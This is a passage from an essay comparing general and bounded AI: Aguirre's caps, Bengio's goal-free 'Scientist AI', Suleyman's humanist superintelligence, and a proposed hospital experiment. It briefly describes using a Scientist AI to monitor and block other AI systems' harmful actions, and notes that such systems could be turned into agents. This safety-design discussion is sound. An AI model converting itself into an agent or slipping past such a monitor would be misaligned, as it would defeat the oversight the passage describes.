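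Aguirre's proposed caps would bind rival companies equally, so none would fall behind the others by obeying, but a country outside the agreement might gain a great deal. Aguirre accepts that curing every disease would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He argues that humanity can wait until AGI is safe, and that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. People with a fatal disease today can't wait, so the case for delay depends on how dangerous AGI would be without it.

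### A system that only explains

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a general system that has no goals. One part generates theories to explain observations, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. If a researcher asks whether a drug will damage the liver, the system might reply that the chance is 4%. It could also screen the proposed actions of other AI systems, estimating the chance that an action would cause harm and blocking it if that chance is too high.

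This approach limits what the system tries to do but keeps its range of subjects as wide as possible. The system would still have no fixed use, so Gebru's objection would apply, but researchers could test its one function. About 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance should turn out to be true. Testers would have to check this subject by subject, since a system could get the overall proportion right and still be overconfident about one subject, such as the liver.

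As with Aguirre's passive systems, someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out that action. Competition would encourage this, because customers pay for systems that finish the work. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, which reduces the competitive pressure on his own researchers but not on companies that might use their results.

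### A promise to stay humanist

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division and a co-founder of DeepMind, set out the company's version of the middle way. He wants extremely capable systems that stay under human control and mostly address particular problems, with medical diagnosis as an early example. Microsoft had already tested a diagnostic system on difficult published cases. It got about 85% right, while a group of doctors working without colleagues or reference books got about 20%. The system had a general model simulate a panel of doctors, and the best version used OpenAI's o3.

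Suleyman therefore mainly limits how the model is used. The underlying model could write advertisements as easily as diagnose a rare infection, and Microsoft decides what to offer. The main objection is that outsiders cannot make the company live up to the word "humanist". Domain-specific products are easier to check, because a hospital can test a diagnostic system on its own patients. But Microsoft could broaden its products whenever it chose, and its competitors already sell general agents. Suleyman announced his superintelligence team less than two weeks after the October 2025 agreement with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own.

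### Tasks that may need a general system

A general system has an advantage when nobody knows in advance what kind of help a person needs. Someone who writes that she can't sleep may need a doctor, a debt adviser or thicker curtains. Bounded tools could serve her only if another component first interpreted her message and chose among them. That component would need broad knowledge and a good command of language, but it wouldn't have to treat insomnia or negotiate with a bank.

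Bounded systems also fall short on rare and unforeseen tasks, since nobody will build a tool for a job that hardly ever comes up. They may also fall short in research that combines distant fields. Bounded tools pass one another only the results that their designers expected to matter, and a discovery may depend on a detail the designers left out. Human specialists overcome this problem by talking to one another, so general language ability might be enough to connect specialised tools.

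None of these cases clearly needs AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, since existing general-purpose models can handle many mixed and unusual requests with a person approving each important step. Only replacing people in most jobs seems to need it, and whether anyone should want that is part of the dispute.

### A fair comparison

The existing contests don't settle the question because the competitors usually differ in size, age, training data and cost as well as in breadth. One task in the 2026 translation contest holds more of this constant. Participants may either shrink a general model or build a specialised one, and the languages and scoring method are the same for both (Gowda, 2026). The task tests whether specialisation gives a better balance of quality and cost, but only for translation.

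A broader test could give two teams the same budget, data and time to build AI for a single institution, such as a hospital. One team would provide a general system, and the other a set of bounded tools with a simple component to direct requests to them. The second team might build its tools from general models, so organisers would also have to run a version that forbade this to find out whether broad training was necessary. Independent specialists would judge the work without knowing which team had produced it. They would count rare, serious errors separately from average quality and track patient outcomes.

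Halfway through, the organisers would add tasks neither team had expected. The general system ought to do better at first, because the other team would have no tool ready. The organisers would then measure how long that team took to build one, what it cost, and how many patients the delay affected. They would also have to record how often the general system attempted a new task it could not do safely.
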